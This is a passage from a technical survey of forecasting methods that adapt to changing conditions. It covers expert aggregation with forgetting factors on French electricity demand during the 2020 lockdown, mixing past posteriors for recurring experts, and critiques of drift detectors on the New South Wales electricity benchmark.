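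Sixteen copies of this regression run in parallel. Fifteen have forgetting factors from 0.95 to 0.9998, giving memory lengths of 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.48 times the one before. The last has γ = 1 and forgets nothing. Each copy updates its coefficients from the latest outcome without refitting to the whole record, so the full 746-day test took less than ten seconds on a desktop computer.

The final forecast is a weighted average of 23 experts, made up of the 16 corrected forecasts and the seven raw ones. The raw forecasts are a fallback for periods when correction adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. The average lies between the lowest and highest expert, but the corrected forecasts can lie well outside the range of the raw ones.

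### How MLpol sets the weights

MELO sets the weights with a rule called MLpol, which comes from Gaillard and colleagues. For every expert j, it keeps a running total of

2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − ỹ_j),

where ŷ is the combined forecast, y the outcome and ỹ_j the expert's forecast. The total is the expert's pseudo-regret. It rises when a small move from the combined forecast towards the expert would have reduced the error, and falls when the move would have increased it. Experts with a negative total get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their totals. If no total is positive, all the experts get equal weight.

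Suppose a slow expert forecasts 100 and has a pseudo-regret of 1,000, while a fast one forecasts 80 and has a pseudo-regret of 0. Demand has just fallen to 80 and stays there. On day 1 the slow expert has all the weight, so the combined forecast is 100, with an error of 20. The slow expert's pseudo-regret does not change, because its forecast equals the combined one. The fast expert's pseudo-regret rises by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800. Its weight on day 2 is 800/1,800, or 44%, and the combined forecast is 91.1.

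That forecast is 11.1 too high. The fast expert gains another 2 × 11.1 × 11.1 = 247, while the slow expert loses 2 × 11.1 × 8.9 = 198. The totals are now 802 and 1,047, so the forecast for day 3 is 88.7. The pattern continues on the following days.

| Day | Pseudo-regret of slow expert | Pseudo-regret of fast expert | Weight of fast expert | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100.0 |
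| 2 | 1,000 | 800 | 44% | 91.1 |
| 3 | 802 | 1,047 | 57% | 88.7 |
| 4 | 606 | 1,198 | 66% | 86.7 |
| 5 | 427 | 1,288 | 75% | 85.0 |
| 6 | 278 | 1,338 | 83% | 83.4 |
| 7 | 164 | 1,361 | 89% | 82.1 |

The first correction is large, and later ones are smaller because the gains shrink as the error does. The speed of correction also depends on the slow expert's initial lead. If that lead had been 10,000 instead of 1,000, the combined forecast would not have fallen below 90 until day 20. MLpol never discounts old pseudo-regret, so it has a memory separate from those of the experts.

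Such a rule usually reacts faster than exponential weighting, because pseudo-regret usually recovers faster than a total of past losses. Suppose the combined forecast is right apart from noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a fast expert with no weight differs from it by a random amount with the same standard deviation. The fast expert's squared error is then on average 1 higher each day, so after 441 quiet days it is 441 behind in total loss. If a break then leaves the combined forecast 3 too high and the fast expert adjusts at once, the expert gains only 8 a day and needs about 55 days to catch up.

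Its pseudo-regret does not fall steadily in the quiet period, because its random differences are as likely to point towards the outcome as away from it. After 441 days the total is typically about 42 above or below zero. The break adds 18 a day at first, enough to make up a deficit of 42 in less than three days. This is probably much of the reason a rule without forgetting could respond to the lockdown within days.

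The original MLpol also gives each expert its own learning rate, which falls as the squared differences between the expert's losses and the learner's accumulate. Wang and colleagues leave these rates out. Gaillard and colleagues prove that, with these rates, regret against an expert is small if its losses have been close to the learner's. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) adds that, for squared error, the bound on regret is also small when the combined forecast is accurate. MLpol needs no tuning, but its regret bound grows with √N instead of √(ln N), where N is the number of experts. For 23 experts, √N is about 4.8 and √(ln N) is about 1.8.

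### The bound for one memory length

The theory starts with a single correction. Let d be the number of coefficients (eight here), h the memory length and P the path length of a benchmark, which is any sequence of coefficients that may change from day to day. Apart from constants and a term that grows with log h, Wang and colleagues prove that the correction's total squared error exceeds the benchmark's by at most

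dT/h + hP.

This has the same structure as Yuan and Lamperski's bound for the forgetting factor. The first term is the price of estimating d coefficients from limited data, and the second is the price of reacting late when the coefficients move. The slope of the sum with respect to h is −dT/h² + P, which is zero at

h = √(dT/P).

The two terms are then equal, and their sum is 2√(dTP). With d = 8 and T = 746, the best memory length is about 77 days for a path length of 1 and about 39 days for a path length of 4. If the benchmark never moves, the second term is zero and the longest memory is best.

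An operator does not know P, but missing the best h by a small factor hardly matters. If h is c times too long or too short, the sum is (c + 1/c)/2 times its minimum. A factor of 2 raises the sum by 25%, while a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large.

This is why the memory lengths in MELO form a geometric grid, in which each length is a fixed multiple of the one before. With a multiple of 1.48, some length in the grid is within a factor of 1.22 of the best one, if the best one is between 20 and 5,000 days. The sum is then at most 2% above its minimum. Three lengths of 20, 316 and 5,000 days would cover the same range, but the sum could be more than twice its minimum. The number of lengths needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the longest and shortest lengths.

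### What the full guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that the combined forecast's total squared error exceeds the smaller of two benchmarks by at most a constant times √((M + K)T), where M is the number of raw forecasts and K the number of corrections. The first benchmark is the total error of the best raw forecast. The second is the error of any moving combination of the forecasts, plus the extra error from tracking it with the best memory length in the grid.

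The proof assumes that the outcomes, the base forecasts, and the coefficients of both the benchmark and the corrections stay within fixed limits. Forgetting does not ensure that the corrections' coefficients do. If two base forecasts move together for a few weeks, recent data provide little basis for dividing the coefficient between them, and the estimates can drift far apart. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the seven coefficients on the base forecasts in the French test. Their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) peaked at 1.69, near the start of the lockdown.

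The proof also cuts off every expert's forecast at a limit B, which the experiments did not do. With these limits, its overhead is 8B²√((M + K)T). For 23 experts and 746 days, that is 1.4B² per day, while the largest possible squared error is only 4B². The theorem therefore shows how fast the daily overhead shrinks as the record grows, but it guarantees almost nothing about a two-year test.

The square root of the number of experts also overstates the overhead of using a fine grid of memory lengths. Neighbouring lengths give similar forecasts, so it is reasonable to compare MELO with the average of several neighbours instead of the best single one. When the comparison is with an average of five, the overhead is smaller by a factor of √5.

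The guarantee for memory length covers only a single length kept for the whole run. It does not ensure that the forecasts match those of an operator who uses a long memory until March 2020, a short one in lockdown and a long one afterwards. The outer rule would need a guarantee like fixed share's to ensure that. Wang and colleagues use MLpol in all their French comparisons, so the results do not show whether fixed share would have done better.

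### Errors before, during and after the lockdown

The test used forecasts of each day's average demand from 1 January 2019 to 15 January 2021, covering 441 days before the lockdown, 56 during it (17 March to 11 May 2020) and 249 afterwards. The errors are not comparable with Obst and colleagues' half-hourly ones, because forecasting a daily average doesn't require forecasting how demand varies within the day.

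The table gives root mean squared errors in megawatts. VIKING, IMM-KF and VBAKF are the Kalman filters that estimate or mix their own adjustment speeds. Each replaces the 16 corrections, while the raw forecasts and MLpol stay the same. Wang and colleagues chose the remaining settings of MELO and the Kalman filters using 2018 data and ran TabICL with its default settings.

| Method | Before | Lockdown | After | Whole test |
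|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model alone | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| MLpol on raw forecasts only | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| MLpol on corrections only | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |
| Raw forecasts and VIKING | 634.0 | 1,185.3 | 599.7 | 680.5 |
| Raw forecasts and IMM-KF | 636.5 | 1,276.7 | 648.6 | 708.7 |
| Raw forecasts and VBAKF | 665.1 | 1,227.4 | 665.4 | 722.8 |
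| TabICL | 670.3 | 2,943.6 | 687.4 | 1,036.2 |
| TabICL with policy index | 668.0 | 1,132.6 | 699.5 | 723.4 |

Compared with combining only the raw forecasts, MELO reduced the error by 35% over the whole test and by 56% during the lockdown. The lockdown made up 7.5% of the days but accounted for about 63% of the total reduction in squared error. Before the lockdown, MELO reduced the error by 10%. In 2018, a year without such a break, it reduced the error by 4%, although Wang and colleagues had used that year to choose one of MELO's settings.

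The weights changed much as the worked example suggests. The five raw forecasts from trees, neural networks and the additive model averaged 41% of the weight before the lockdown and 2% during it. The corrections had 88% during the lockdown, with half of that on memory lengths below 100 days. Almost all the rest went to the forecast that repeats yesterday's demand, whose weight rose from 0.5% to 9.7%. That forecast was the least accurate of the seven over the whole test, but it had the lowest lockdown error of any raw forecast because it didn't rely on a relation learned from older data.

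Keeping the raw forecasts as a fallback reduced the error by 31 MW before the lockdown and raised it by 12 MW during the lockdown. Neither difference was statistically significant. For IMM-KF, adding the raw forecasts raised the lockdown error much more, from 1,086.5 MW, almost the same as MELO's, to 1,276.7 MW. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because IMM-KF mixes its speeds internally and passes on a single forecast, so MLpol cannot select the fast part of the mixture.

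Wang and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences by comparing the methods on 10,000 artificial records, each assembled from randomly drawn blocks of 14 consecutive days of the test record, or 7 days for the lockdown. MELO's overall advantage over VIKING was 25 MW (95% interval 2 to 51), and its advantages over the other two filters were clearer. None of the three differences was significant for the lockdown alone.

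### How much the many memories added

Most of the improvement came from correcting the forecasts rather than from using many memory lengths. The best single correction had an overall error of 687.5 MW and achieved 91% of MELO's improvement over the raw combination, though nobody could have identified it in advance. The worst of the 15 corrections that forget had an error of 751.4 MW, still a quarter below the raw combination's. MELO's error was 5% lower than the best correction's and 13% lower than the worst's, but the 5% difference was just short of statistical significance.

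The most accurate memory length was about 1,030 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,370 days afterwards. The five corrections with memory lengths below 100 days were the best five during the lockdown, but before it they all did worse than the raw combination, though one only slightly. An operator who had known the best length for each period and the dates of the lockdown in advance could have switched between the three corrections and had an overall error of 662.8 MW. MELO did slightly better without that knowledge, because it also used the raw forecasts and because errors partly cancel in an average.

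Wang and colleagues stress that these memory lengths are nominal. After each update, they also slightly increased the estimated uncertainty of the coefficients, as a Kalman filter does to allow for coefficients that change over time. The increase is proportional to 1 − γ, so it is zero for the correction that never forgets.

This small addition seems to have mattered a lot. The correction with a memory length of 5,000 days had a lockdown error of 1,446 MW, compared with 3,212 MW for the correction that never forgets (γ = 1). The gap is surprising because, with a 5,000-day memory, an outcome from the first day of the test still has 92% of its full weight at the start of the lockdown, so the two corrections should behave almost identically. The "slow" corrections therefore adjusted much faster than their memory lengths suggest, and the results are better evidence for using a range of speeds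 than for any particular number of days.

Adding more base models did not make forgetting unnecessary. Wang and colleagues repeated the test for all 127 subsets of the seven base models. When MLpol combined only raw forecasts, the average overall error fell from about 1,900 MW with one model to 1,004 MW with all seven, but the lockdown error with all seven was still 2,453 MW. With the corrections included, two base models were enough on average to beat the raw combination of all seven.

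### A foundation model and a policy index

TabICL is a neural network, pretrained on many tables, that forecasts directly from labelled examples in its input. In this test it received all past days every morning, which kept it up to date. But the few lockdown days had little influence among thousands of ordinary ones, and TabICL's lockdown error was higher than that of the raw combination.

The second version of TabICL also received the Oxford Government Response Index, a daily score of the strictness and extent of government measures against the pandemic. Its lockdown error fell from 2,944 to 1,133 MW, probably because the index separated lockdown days from ordinary ones, so the network could rely on the few examples that resembled the current day. The index did not improve the forecast after the lockdown.

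MELO had a significantly lower overall error than this version, although it received no information about policy. During lockdown, their errors were too close to tell which was more accurate. When Wang and colleagues added the forecast from TabICL with the index to MELO, both as an expert and as an input to the corrections, MELO's overall error fell from 655.8 to 601.9 MW and its lockdown error from 1,086 to 896 MW. As with the declared break and the Italian data, information from outside the demand series helped most when few new outcomes were available.

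### Where the gain was small

Wang and colleagues also tested MELO on two datasets from TabReD, a collection of industrial prediction problems with time-ordered records. One task was to forecast temperatures at weather stations in July 2023, with about 40,000 test cases, and the other was to forecast food delivery times, with about 37,000. Compared with MLpol on the raw forecasts, MELO reduced the error by only 0.30% for temperatures and 0.24% for delivery times.

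They attribute this to the base predictors making nearly the same mistakes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.97 for temperature and 0.98 for deliveries, compared with 0.43 in the first 300 days of the French test. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the root mean squared error by √((1 + ρ)/2). This reduces the error by 15% when ρ is 0.43 but by less than 1% when ρ is 0.97. Adding a deliberately untuned model to the TabReD tests lowered the average correlation by less than 0.01, so the similarity probably comes from the data rather than the tuning.

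Correlated errors can't fully explain the small gains on TabReD, though. If all the models had become biased in the same direction, the constant in each correction could have removed that bias, however similar their errors were. In the French lockdown the trained models failed together, yet the gain was largest then. The small gains therefore also suggest that the TabReD periods contained little lasting bias to correct. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the correlation on validation data before using MELO, but a small gain in a quiet validation period would not rule out a large one after a break.

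### Limits of the French test

The main result comes from one national series with essentially one large break. France had a second, milder lockdown in autumn 2020, but the results include it in the 249 days after the first lockdown. Resampling blocks of days shows how much the result depends on particular weeks of the first lockdown, but not how MELO would do in a different kind of crisis. Even for that lockdown, the 95% interval for MELO's error ran from 600 to 1,323 MW.

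The base predictors were also frozen, and by the end of the test their training data were two years old. This made the raw combination a weaker baseline than an operator would normally have. For example, after the lockdown, TabICL without the policy index had an error of 1,138 MW when it received only the original training data and 687 MW when it received new days as they came in. Retraining would probably have closed part of the gap between MELO and the raw combination in that period. As in Obst and colleagues' test, all the methods also had the advantage of observed temperatures.

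Finally, MELO needs to receive outcomes promptly. In the test, it received each day's demand before forecasting the next day. On the weekly schedule that Das and colleagues used, neither the correction coefficients nor the expert weights would have changed in the first week of lockdown.

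## Conditions that return: keeping what a reset would discard

When France entered its second lockdown in autumn 2020, data from the first were only months old. But the correction that did best in the first lockdown had a memory length of 44 days, so by the end of October even the latest outcome from that lockdown had only about 2% of its original weight.

Seasons pose the same problem more regularly. In their survey *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used Chronos, a pretrained forecasting network, to forecast a winter peak in electricity demand from inputs of increasing length. With less than about 90 days of data, extra history made no difference. The error dropped sharply once the input reached back to the previous winter's peak, some 275 to 302 days earlier, and levelled off beyond 450 days. The test covered only two forecast periods, but it shows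 that the most useful data can be much older than data that don't help.

### Two conditions and one memory

Suppose demand is normally 100, falls to 80 for 20 days and then returns to 100. A forecaster tracks the level by exponential forgetting with a daily factor γ. Ignoring noise, the estimate after the 20 days is 80 + 20γ²⁰. The table compares this estimate with both levels.

| Memory length | Distance from 80, the temporary level | Distance from 100, the normal level |
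|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| 20 days | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 100 days | 16.4 | 3.6 |

The forecaster needs a memory shorter than 20 days to follow the episode, but longer than 20 days to remember the normal level when it returns, because normal conditions ended 20 days earlier. The two distances add up to 20 for any forgetting factor. Storing a separate estimate for each condition avoids this conflict, but the forecaster then has to decide which estimate applies.

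Forgetting does little harm when the forecaster only has to estimate a single level, because with a 5-day memory its error halves about three days after the old conditions return. Forgetting does more harm when relearning is slow, for example when the forecaster has to find one good expert among thousands.

### Mixing past posteriors

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, study a long list of experts of which only a few are ever best, so that the lead passes back and forth among them. Yoav Freund had posed the problem and suggested running fixed share separately on every possible small group. With 20,000 experts, there are 1.3 trillion groups of three. Bousquet and Warmuth's method needs only one set of weights and a record of its past values:

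1. Give all N experts equal weight, and store these weights as v₀.
2. At step t, combine the experts' forecasts using the current weights.
3. Once the outcome is known, update the weights by ordinary exponential weighting. Store the result, called the posterior, as v_t.
4. For the next step, mix the new posterior with the average of all the earlier stored weights:

w_(t+1) = (1 − α)v_t + α(v₀ + v₁ + … + v_(t−1))/t.

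Fixed share does essentially the same but mixes in only the equal weights v₀. Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, liken this to a "weak restart". Mixing in equal weights gives every expert the same small chance of recovery, even if it has never predicted well, whereas mixing in the average of past posteriors favours experts that once led.

Bousquet and Warmuth's basic experiment shows how much this helps. They simulated 20,000 experts over 1,400 steps. The best expert changed every 200 steps, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Whichever expert was best had a mean squared error of 0.0075, compared with 0.083 for the others. They set the switching rate α to 0.43%, the true frequency of switches.

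Expert 1 becomes best again at step 401. Under fixed share, its weight may have fallen to about α/20,000, or 0.0000002. If it held most of the weight in half of the stored posteriors, averaging them keeps its weight near α/2, or 0.002. With the experiment's learning rate of 2, its weight relative to the previous leader's grows by about 16% per step, so it needs roughly 100 steps to catch up under fixed share and 40 with past posteriors. In the experiment, averaging past posteriors led to faster recovery than fixed share whenever an earlier expert returned.

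The benefit was clearest when the good periods were short. In another simulation, one expert was best for 200 steps at a time, and a second was best for the 50 steps in between. Fixed share could not raise the second expert's weight in time, and it did worse than ordinary exponential weighting, which stayed with the first expert. Mixing past posteriors also missed the first few short periods, but each one left the second expert with a little more weight in the record. After five of them, the second expert's weight could recover within the 50 steps.

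Remembering can increase loss when no earlier condition returns. In a test where ten experts took turns being the best for 200 steps each, mixing past posteriors had a slightly higher loss than fixed share during the first cycle, when no new leader had led before, and a clearly lower loss once the cycle repeated. With a single switch and no return, the two methods performed identically. All these data were artificial, and Bousquet and Warmuth tuned the methods using the true number of switches and of recurring experts, which an operator would not know.

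The learner can update the average in step 4 as it goes, so it needs to store only one extra set of weights. Another version weights past posteriors in inverse proportion to their age. It has a better guarantee but performed about the same in the experiments.

### Why a return costs less than a discovery

For squared error and similar losses, the learner's extra loss while one expert leads is at most a constant times

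ln(the expert's weight at the end/its weight at the start),

plus a small charge for mixing at each step. An expert that starts with weight 1/N and ends near 1 therefore costs about ln N. Under fixed share, every new leader starts from about α/N, so the learner pays ln N + ln(1/α) at every switch. With past posteriors, a returning expert starts with at least α/t times the weight it had when it last led. Its return costs ln t + ln(1/α), and the learner pays ln N only once for each expert that ever leads.

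Counting the possible sequences leads to the same conclusion. In the ten-expert simulation, which has 30 segments, choosing one of 20,000 experts for each segment adds 30 × ln 20,000, or 297, to the natural logarithm of the count. Choosing the group of ten once adds 84, and choosing one of its members for each segment adds 66, for a total of 150. Locating the 29 switches adds about 181 in both cases. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) accordingly recommends the method for long lists from which few experts are ever needed. For losses without the required curvature, *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) proves a bound in which ln N again multiplies only the number of distinct leaders.

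The guarantee can be weak. When the first of the ten experts returns at step 2,001, ln t is 7.6, not far below ln N at 9.9. In practice the penalty for returning is much smaller, because the proof counts only one of the posteriors stored during the expert's earlier lead. If the expert dominated 200 of the 2,000 posteriors, it starts with a tenth of the shared weight, and the corresponding penalty is ln 10, or 2.3.

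### Returning coefficients

A forecaster who fits a regression has no finite list of experts, because each coefficient can take any value. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, ask whether remembering can still reduce regret. Suppose the regression has d coefficients whose best values switch k times among m recurring settings. Treating every point on a fine grid of coefficient values as an expert would give regret of order md + k, apart from logarithmic factors. But with eight coefficients and only 100 values for each, the grid would contain 10¹⁶ experts.

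Practical methods relearn the coefficients after each switch, and their regret is of order dk for d coefficients and k switches. With two settings, eight coefficients and 100 switches, the formulas give 800 for relearning and 116 for the grid, ignoring constants and logarithms. Assos and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee regret of a lower order than about k√d, or 283 here, even with only two settings. Their proof assumes an unproven conjecture, of a widely studied type, about how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a random network. The limit applies to the worst case, so a fast method may still do better on real data.

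When a predictor estimates a mean under squared error, relearning adds only about k to the total loss, however many settings recur, so remembering helps little, as in the demand example.

The operator must also decide whether an expert should keep learning while it is out of use. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) distinguishes between experts that learn from all the data and experts that learn only while in use, and extends mixing past posteriors to the second kind. The distinction would matter for MELO, because all its corrections keep learning. Restoring the weight of its 44-day correction in a second lockdown would make MELO adjust quickly again, but would not recover the coefficients learned in the first lockdown.

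### Two memory slots for ten options

A simpler solution is to keep separate slow and fast memories. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *RoMeRL* for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and can consult notes on earlier attempts. They first ran a small simulation without a language model. At each step, the learner chose one of ten options and saw only whether that option succeeded. The best option succeeded 95% of the time and the others 5%.

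One option was best for the first 100 steps. Three others were then best for 25 steps each, and the first was best again for the last 100. By the reasoning in the two-condition example, a single memory would have to be shorter than 25 steps to follow the temporary options but longer than 75 steps to remember the original one.

Every learner had two memory slots and the same rule for choosing and exploring. A slow slot held an option with one of the strongest total records of success, and an adaptive slot held a recently successful option. The learner with one of each kept the option with the best record in its slow slot and the most recently successful other option in its adaptive slot. The table shows average regret over 500 runs, scaled so that the learner with two slow slots scores 100. Regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option.

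| Memory slots | Regret | Delay after a shift | Delay after the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slow | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two adaptive | 77 | 56 | 150 |
| One slow, one adaptive | 69 | 58 | 26 |

Two adaptive slots followed the temporary changes slightly faster than the mixed pair. But by the time the original option returned, newer successes had overwritten it, and the learner took almost six times as long as the mixed pair to find it again. The mixed pair had 10% less regret overall. Two slow slots also retained the original option, but they took nearly four times as long as the mixed pair to go back to it, for reasons that are less obvious.

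The design favors the mixed pair because three temporary options are enough to push the original out of two adaptive slots, whereas one would usually have left room for the original too. The option that returned also had by far the longest record. If one of the 25-step options had returned after the other two, the slow slot would still have held the original and would not have helped.

The full system keeps up to four notes per task, separating successes from failures and lasting evidence from recent evidence. In the last round of repeated operating-system tasks, it succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for an earlier system limited to four notes per task. On database tasks, the figures were 68.0% and 64.5%. The two systems differ in several ways, so these gains show little about how much it helps to keep lasting and recent evidence separate.

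### A close match from an obsolete period

Many forecasting systems search an archive for past periods that resemble the present and base their forecasts on what happened next. Nguyen and colleagues warn that after a lasting shift, a close match can produce a confident but wrong forecast. Their example is an exchange rate that a government held fixed for a long time and then allowed to float.

Suppose the rate has barely moved for two weeks. The archive contains hundreds of equally quiet fortnights from the fixed period, nearly all followed by another quiet day. These matches had similar outcomes, so a system that estimates uncertainty from their spread will forecast almost no movement. But a floating rate can also be quiet for two weeks and then jump. Adding more matches from the fixed period would only make the forecast look more certain.

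Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this danger with a chart but do not measure how often it occurs. They note that researchers mostly evaluate such systems by their final accuracy, and propose also testing whether the retrieved information is still valid.

Mixing past posteriors is less prone to the problem. It gives an expert that used to perform best only a little extra weight, and the expert has to forecast well again before it gains much more. A system that retrieves old episodes by similarity can rely on one before any new outcome has tested it.

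### Telling a return from a resemblance

Testing whether an old relation between inputs and outcomes has returned requires new outcomes, because the inputs can match even if the relation has changed. Suppose the old condition and its alternative imply mean outcomes that differ by δ, with normal noise of variance σ². Each new outcome then adds an average of δ²/(2σ²) to the natural log of the odds in favour of the true condition. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 takes about six outcomes if δ equals σ, but about 150 if δ is a fifth of σ.

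A test of whether an old condition has returned should compare the stored model with a newly fitted one as well as the current one. If the current model forecasts 80, the stored model forecasts 100 and outcomes are near 120, the stored model is more accurate than the current one even though its condition has not returned. A model fitted to the latest outcomes would soon be more accurate than both.

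Each stored forecast also needs its own score. Yang and colleagues describe how a useless note can gain a good score when an agent retrieves it with useful ones and they all share the credit. They blanked out 10% of the notes in an earlier system and ran it for ten rounds. The blank notes' scores still rose 3.7 times on average, and 7.2 times when they encouraged the system to try rarely used notes.

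An operator can check whether an archive has become obsolete by comparing the errors of past forecasts based on equally close matches from before and after a suspected break. If the older matches produced clearly worse forecasts, closeness alone is not a good reason to use them. Records of a condition that has returned many times, such as winter, also deserve more trust than records of one that has occurred only once before.

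Outside information can show sooner than the data itself whether an earlier condition has returned. Nguyen and colleagues recommend storing related facts, such as news and economic conditions, alongside each episode. For the exchange rate, the decisive fact is whether the government still defends the fixed rate. The rate can stay steady either way, so it may not show the difference until the first large jump, which the forecast was supposed to allow for.

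## Electricity prices in New South Wales: alarms that raise accuracy without finding change

A change detector lets a predictor keep all its data while conditions are stable and discard them only after an alarm. Researchers have often judged detectors by whether discarding data after their alarms makes forecasts more accurate. The most popular test data come from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, and on these data, higher accuracy is weak evidence that a detector has found a shift.

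Michael Harries published the dataset in 1999. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from 1996 to 1998, with inputs such as recent consumption and prices in the state and its neighbours. Each record is labelled UP or DOWN, and 58% are DOWN. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) calls it probably the most used dataset for this kind of work. Researchers normally use the "test and then train" scheme on these data.

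*Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) describes the label as showing whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. This is more precise than the description in many papers, which call it a rise or fall in the price. A price well above its daily average usually stays there for several hours, so the same label tends to appear many times in a row.

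### How DDM and ADWIN raise alarms

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced the drift detection method, DDM, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It treats a model's errors much as a factory treats defective products. Let p_i be the share of wrong forecasts among the i records since the last reset. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of this share is

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It then distinguishes two levels:

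- Warning: p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min. DDM starts to store new records.
- Alarm: p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min. DDM builds a new model from the stored records and restarts its count.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 20% of 1,000 records, and a structural break then raises its error rate to 40%. The share p_i rises slowly because it still includes those 1,000 records. Ignoring chance, the warning comes about 69 records after the break and the alarm about 147 records after it, so the new model starts with the roughly 78 records between the two.

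ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct forecast, and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ records and a newer part with n₁. It drops old records when the error rates of the two parts differ by at least

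ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The operator chooses δ, which limits the probability that ADWIN cuts the window at any one step if nothing has changed. With δ = 0.002, 1,000 records before the same break and 226 after it, m is 184 and ε is 0.1998. The error rates differ by 0.2, which is more than ε, so ADWIN cuts the window. One record earlier, ε is 0.2001, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. Software often uses a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, so it reacts sooner.

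The length of the quiet period before the break affects the two detectors differently.

| Records before the break | Delay of DDM | Delay of ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 147 | 226 |
| 10,000 | 418 | 215 |

After a long quiet period, DDM takes longer to detect a change because it averages errors over the whole time since its last reset. ADWIN can compare the newest records with the rest, so its delay hardly changes. A detector therefore has its own memory, in addition to that of the model it monitors.

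The formulas for both detectors assume that errors are independent. But a model that misjudges a long run of UP labels makes many errors in a row, which can look like a lasting rise in its error rate. ADWIN also detects falls in the error rate, so it can cut the window when a model has improved. Resetting the model then would discard useful learning.

### Random alarms and repeated labels

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested random alarms. Her predictor used none of the inputs and forecast the most common label since the last alarm. After each record, an alarm occurred with probability ρ and erased the predictor's memory.

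Without alarms (ρ = 0), the predictor always forecast DOWN and was right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rose as alarms became more frequent, even though the alarms were unrelated to any change in the market. With an alarm after every record, the predictor kept only one label, repeated it as the next forecast, and was right 85% of the time.

If the labels were independent, two successive labels would match 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²), and frequent alarms would lower accuracy from 58% to 51%. In the data, successive labels match 85% of the time, so the label changes about once every seven records, or three and a half hours. The correlation between successive labels is 0.7. If this correlation shrank by the same factor with each further step, a label would match the one from two records earlier 75% of the time and the one from five records earlier 59% of the time. The real correlation also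 peaks at multiples of 24 hours, because consumption follows a daily cycle.

When prices are correlated over time, as in many economic series, a very short memory works well for a predictor that uses only past labels, even if the process behind the prices never changes.

Žliobaitė recommends comparing every adaptive method with the rule that repeats the last label. Only two of the 12 methods she ran were more accurate than this rule, which reached 85.3%. A classifier with DDM reached 82.7%. She also collected 17 accuracies from published papers, and 11 were below the rule's.

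The last-label rule works only if each outcome arrives before the next forecast. If outcomes arrive a day late, the fair comparison is a rule that repeats the latest known label. When the last label is available and useful, a model can also take it as an input, as EDF's model does with past demand. The model can then use the latest outcome without discarding what it learned from earlier ones.

*Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) extends the criticism to the usual way of testing detectors. Researchers attach a new detector to a classifier, replace the classifier at every alarm and treat higher accuracy as evidence that the detector works. Bifet shows that a mechanism that detects nothing can also raise accuracy when successive labels depend on one another. As Almeida and colleagues recount, alarms at regular intervals did better than some leading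 detectors on the electricity data and on a dataset of forest types. Bifet therefore proposes measuring false alarms and missed shifts directly, on artificial data where the researcher knows when each shift occurs.

### Replacing the detector with chance

Almeida and colleagues compared alarms from drift detectors with random alarms in two kinds of model. One was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as records arrive. Each alarm, whether from DDM or random, reset the tree. The other was an ensemble of 30 such trees, which normally uses ADWIN to raise alarms. Each alarm replaced the worst-performing tree. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

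| Data | Tree, no resets | Tree, random alarms | Tree, DDM | Ensemble, random alarms | Ensemble, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Poker hands | 76.1 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| Simulated breaks | 86.2 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Simulated drift | 87.1 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 93.3 |

On the electricity data, random alarms improved the single tree's accuracy about two thirds as much as DDM did. In the ensemble, random alarms worked as well as ADWIN, so the ensemble's high accuracy on these data seems to come from combining many trees rather than from the timing of the alarms.

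Almeida and colleagues gave the random alarms an advantage by choosing the alarm rate with the highest accuracy on each dataset. For the simulated drift, the best rate for the single tree was zero, so the "random" version never reset the tree. DDM still improved the single tree in both simulations, where the shifts were real.

The task in the poker data is to name a hand from its five cards, and the rules of poker do not change. Souza and colleagues found that a widely used version of the file lists the hands in a different order from the original. Predicting the previous hand's label again is right 43% of the time in the original, as one would expect from independent hands, and 75% of the time in the reordered version. Random resets raised the tree's accuracy on the data Almeida and colleagues used, although the relation between cards and hands had not changed. ADWIN helped the ensemble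 much more than random alarms did, presumably because it responded to changes in which hands were common. Such alarms can be useful even when old examples are still correct.

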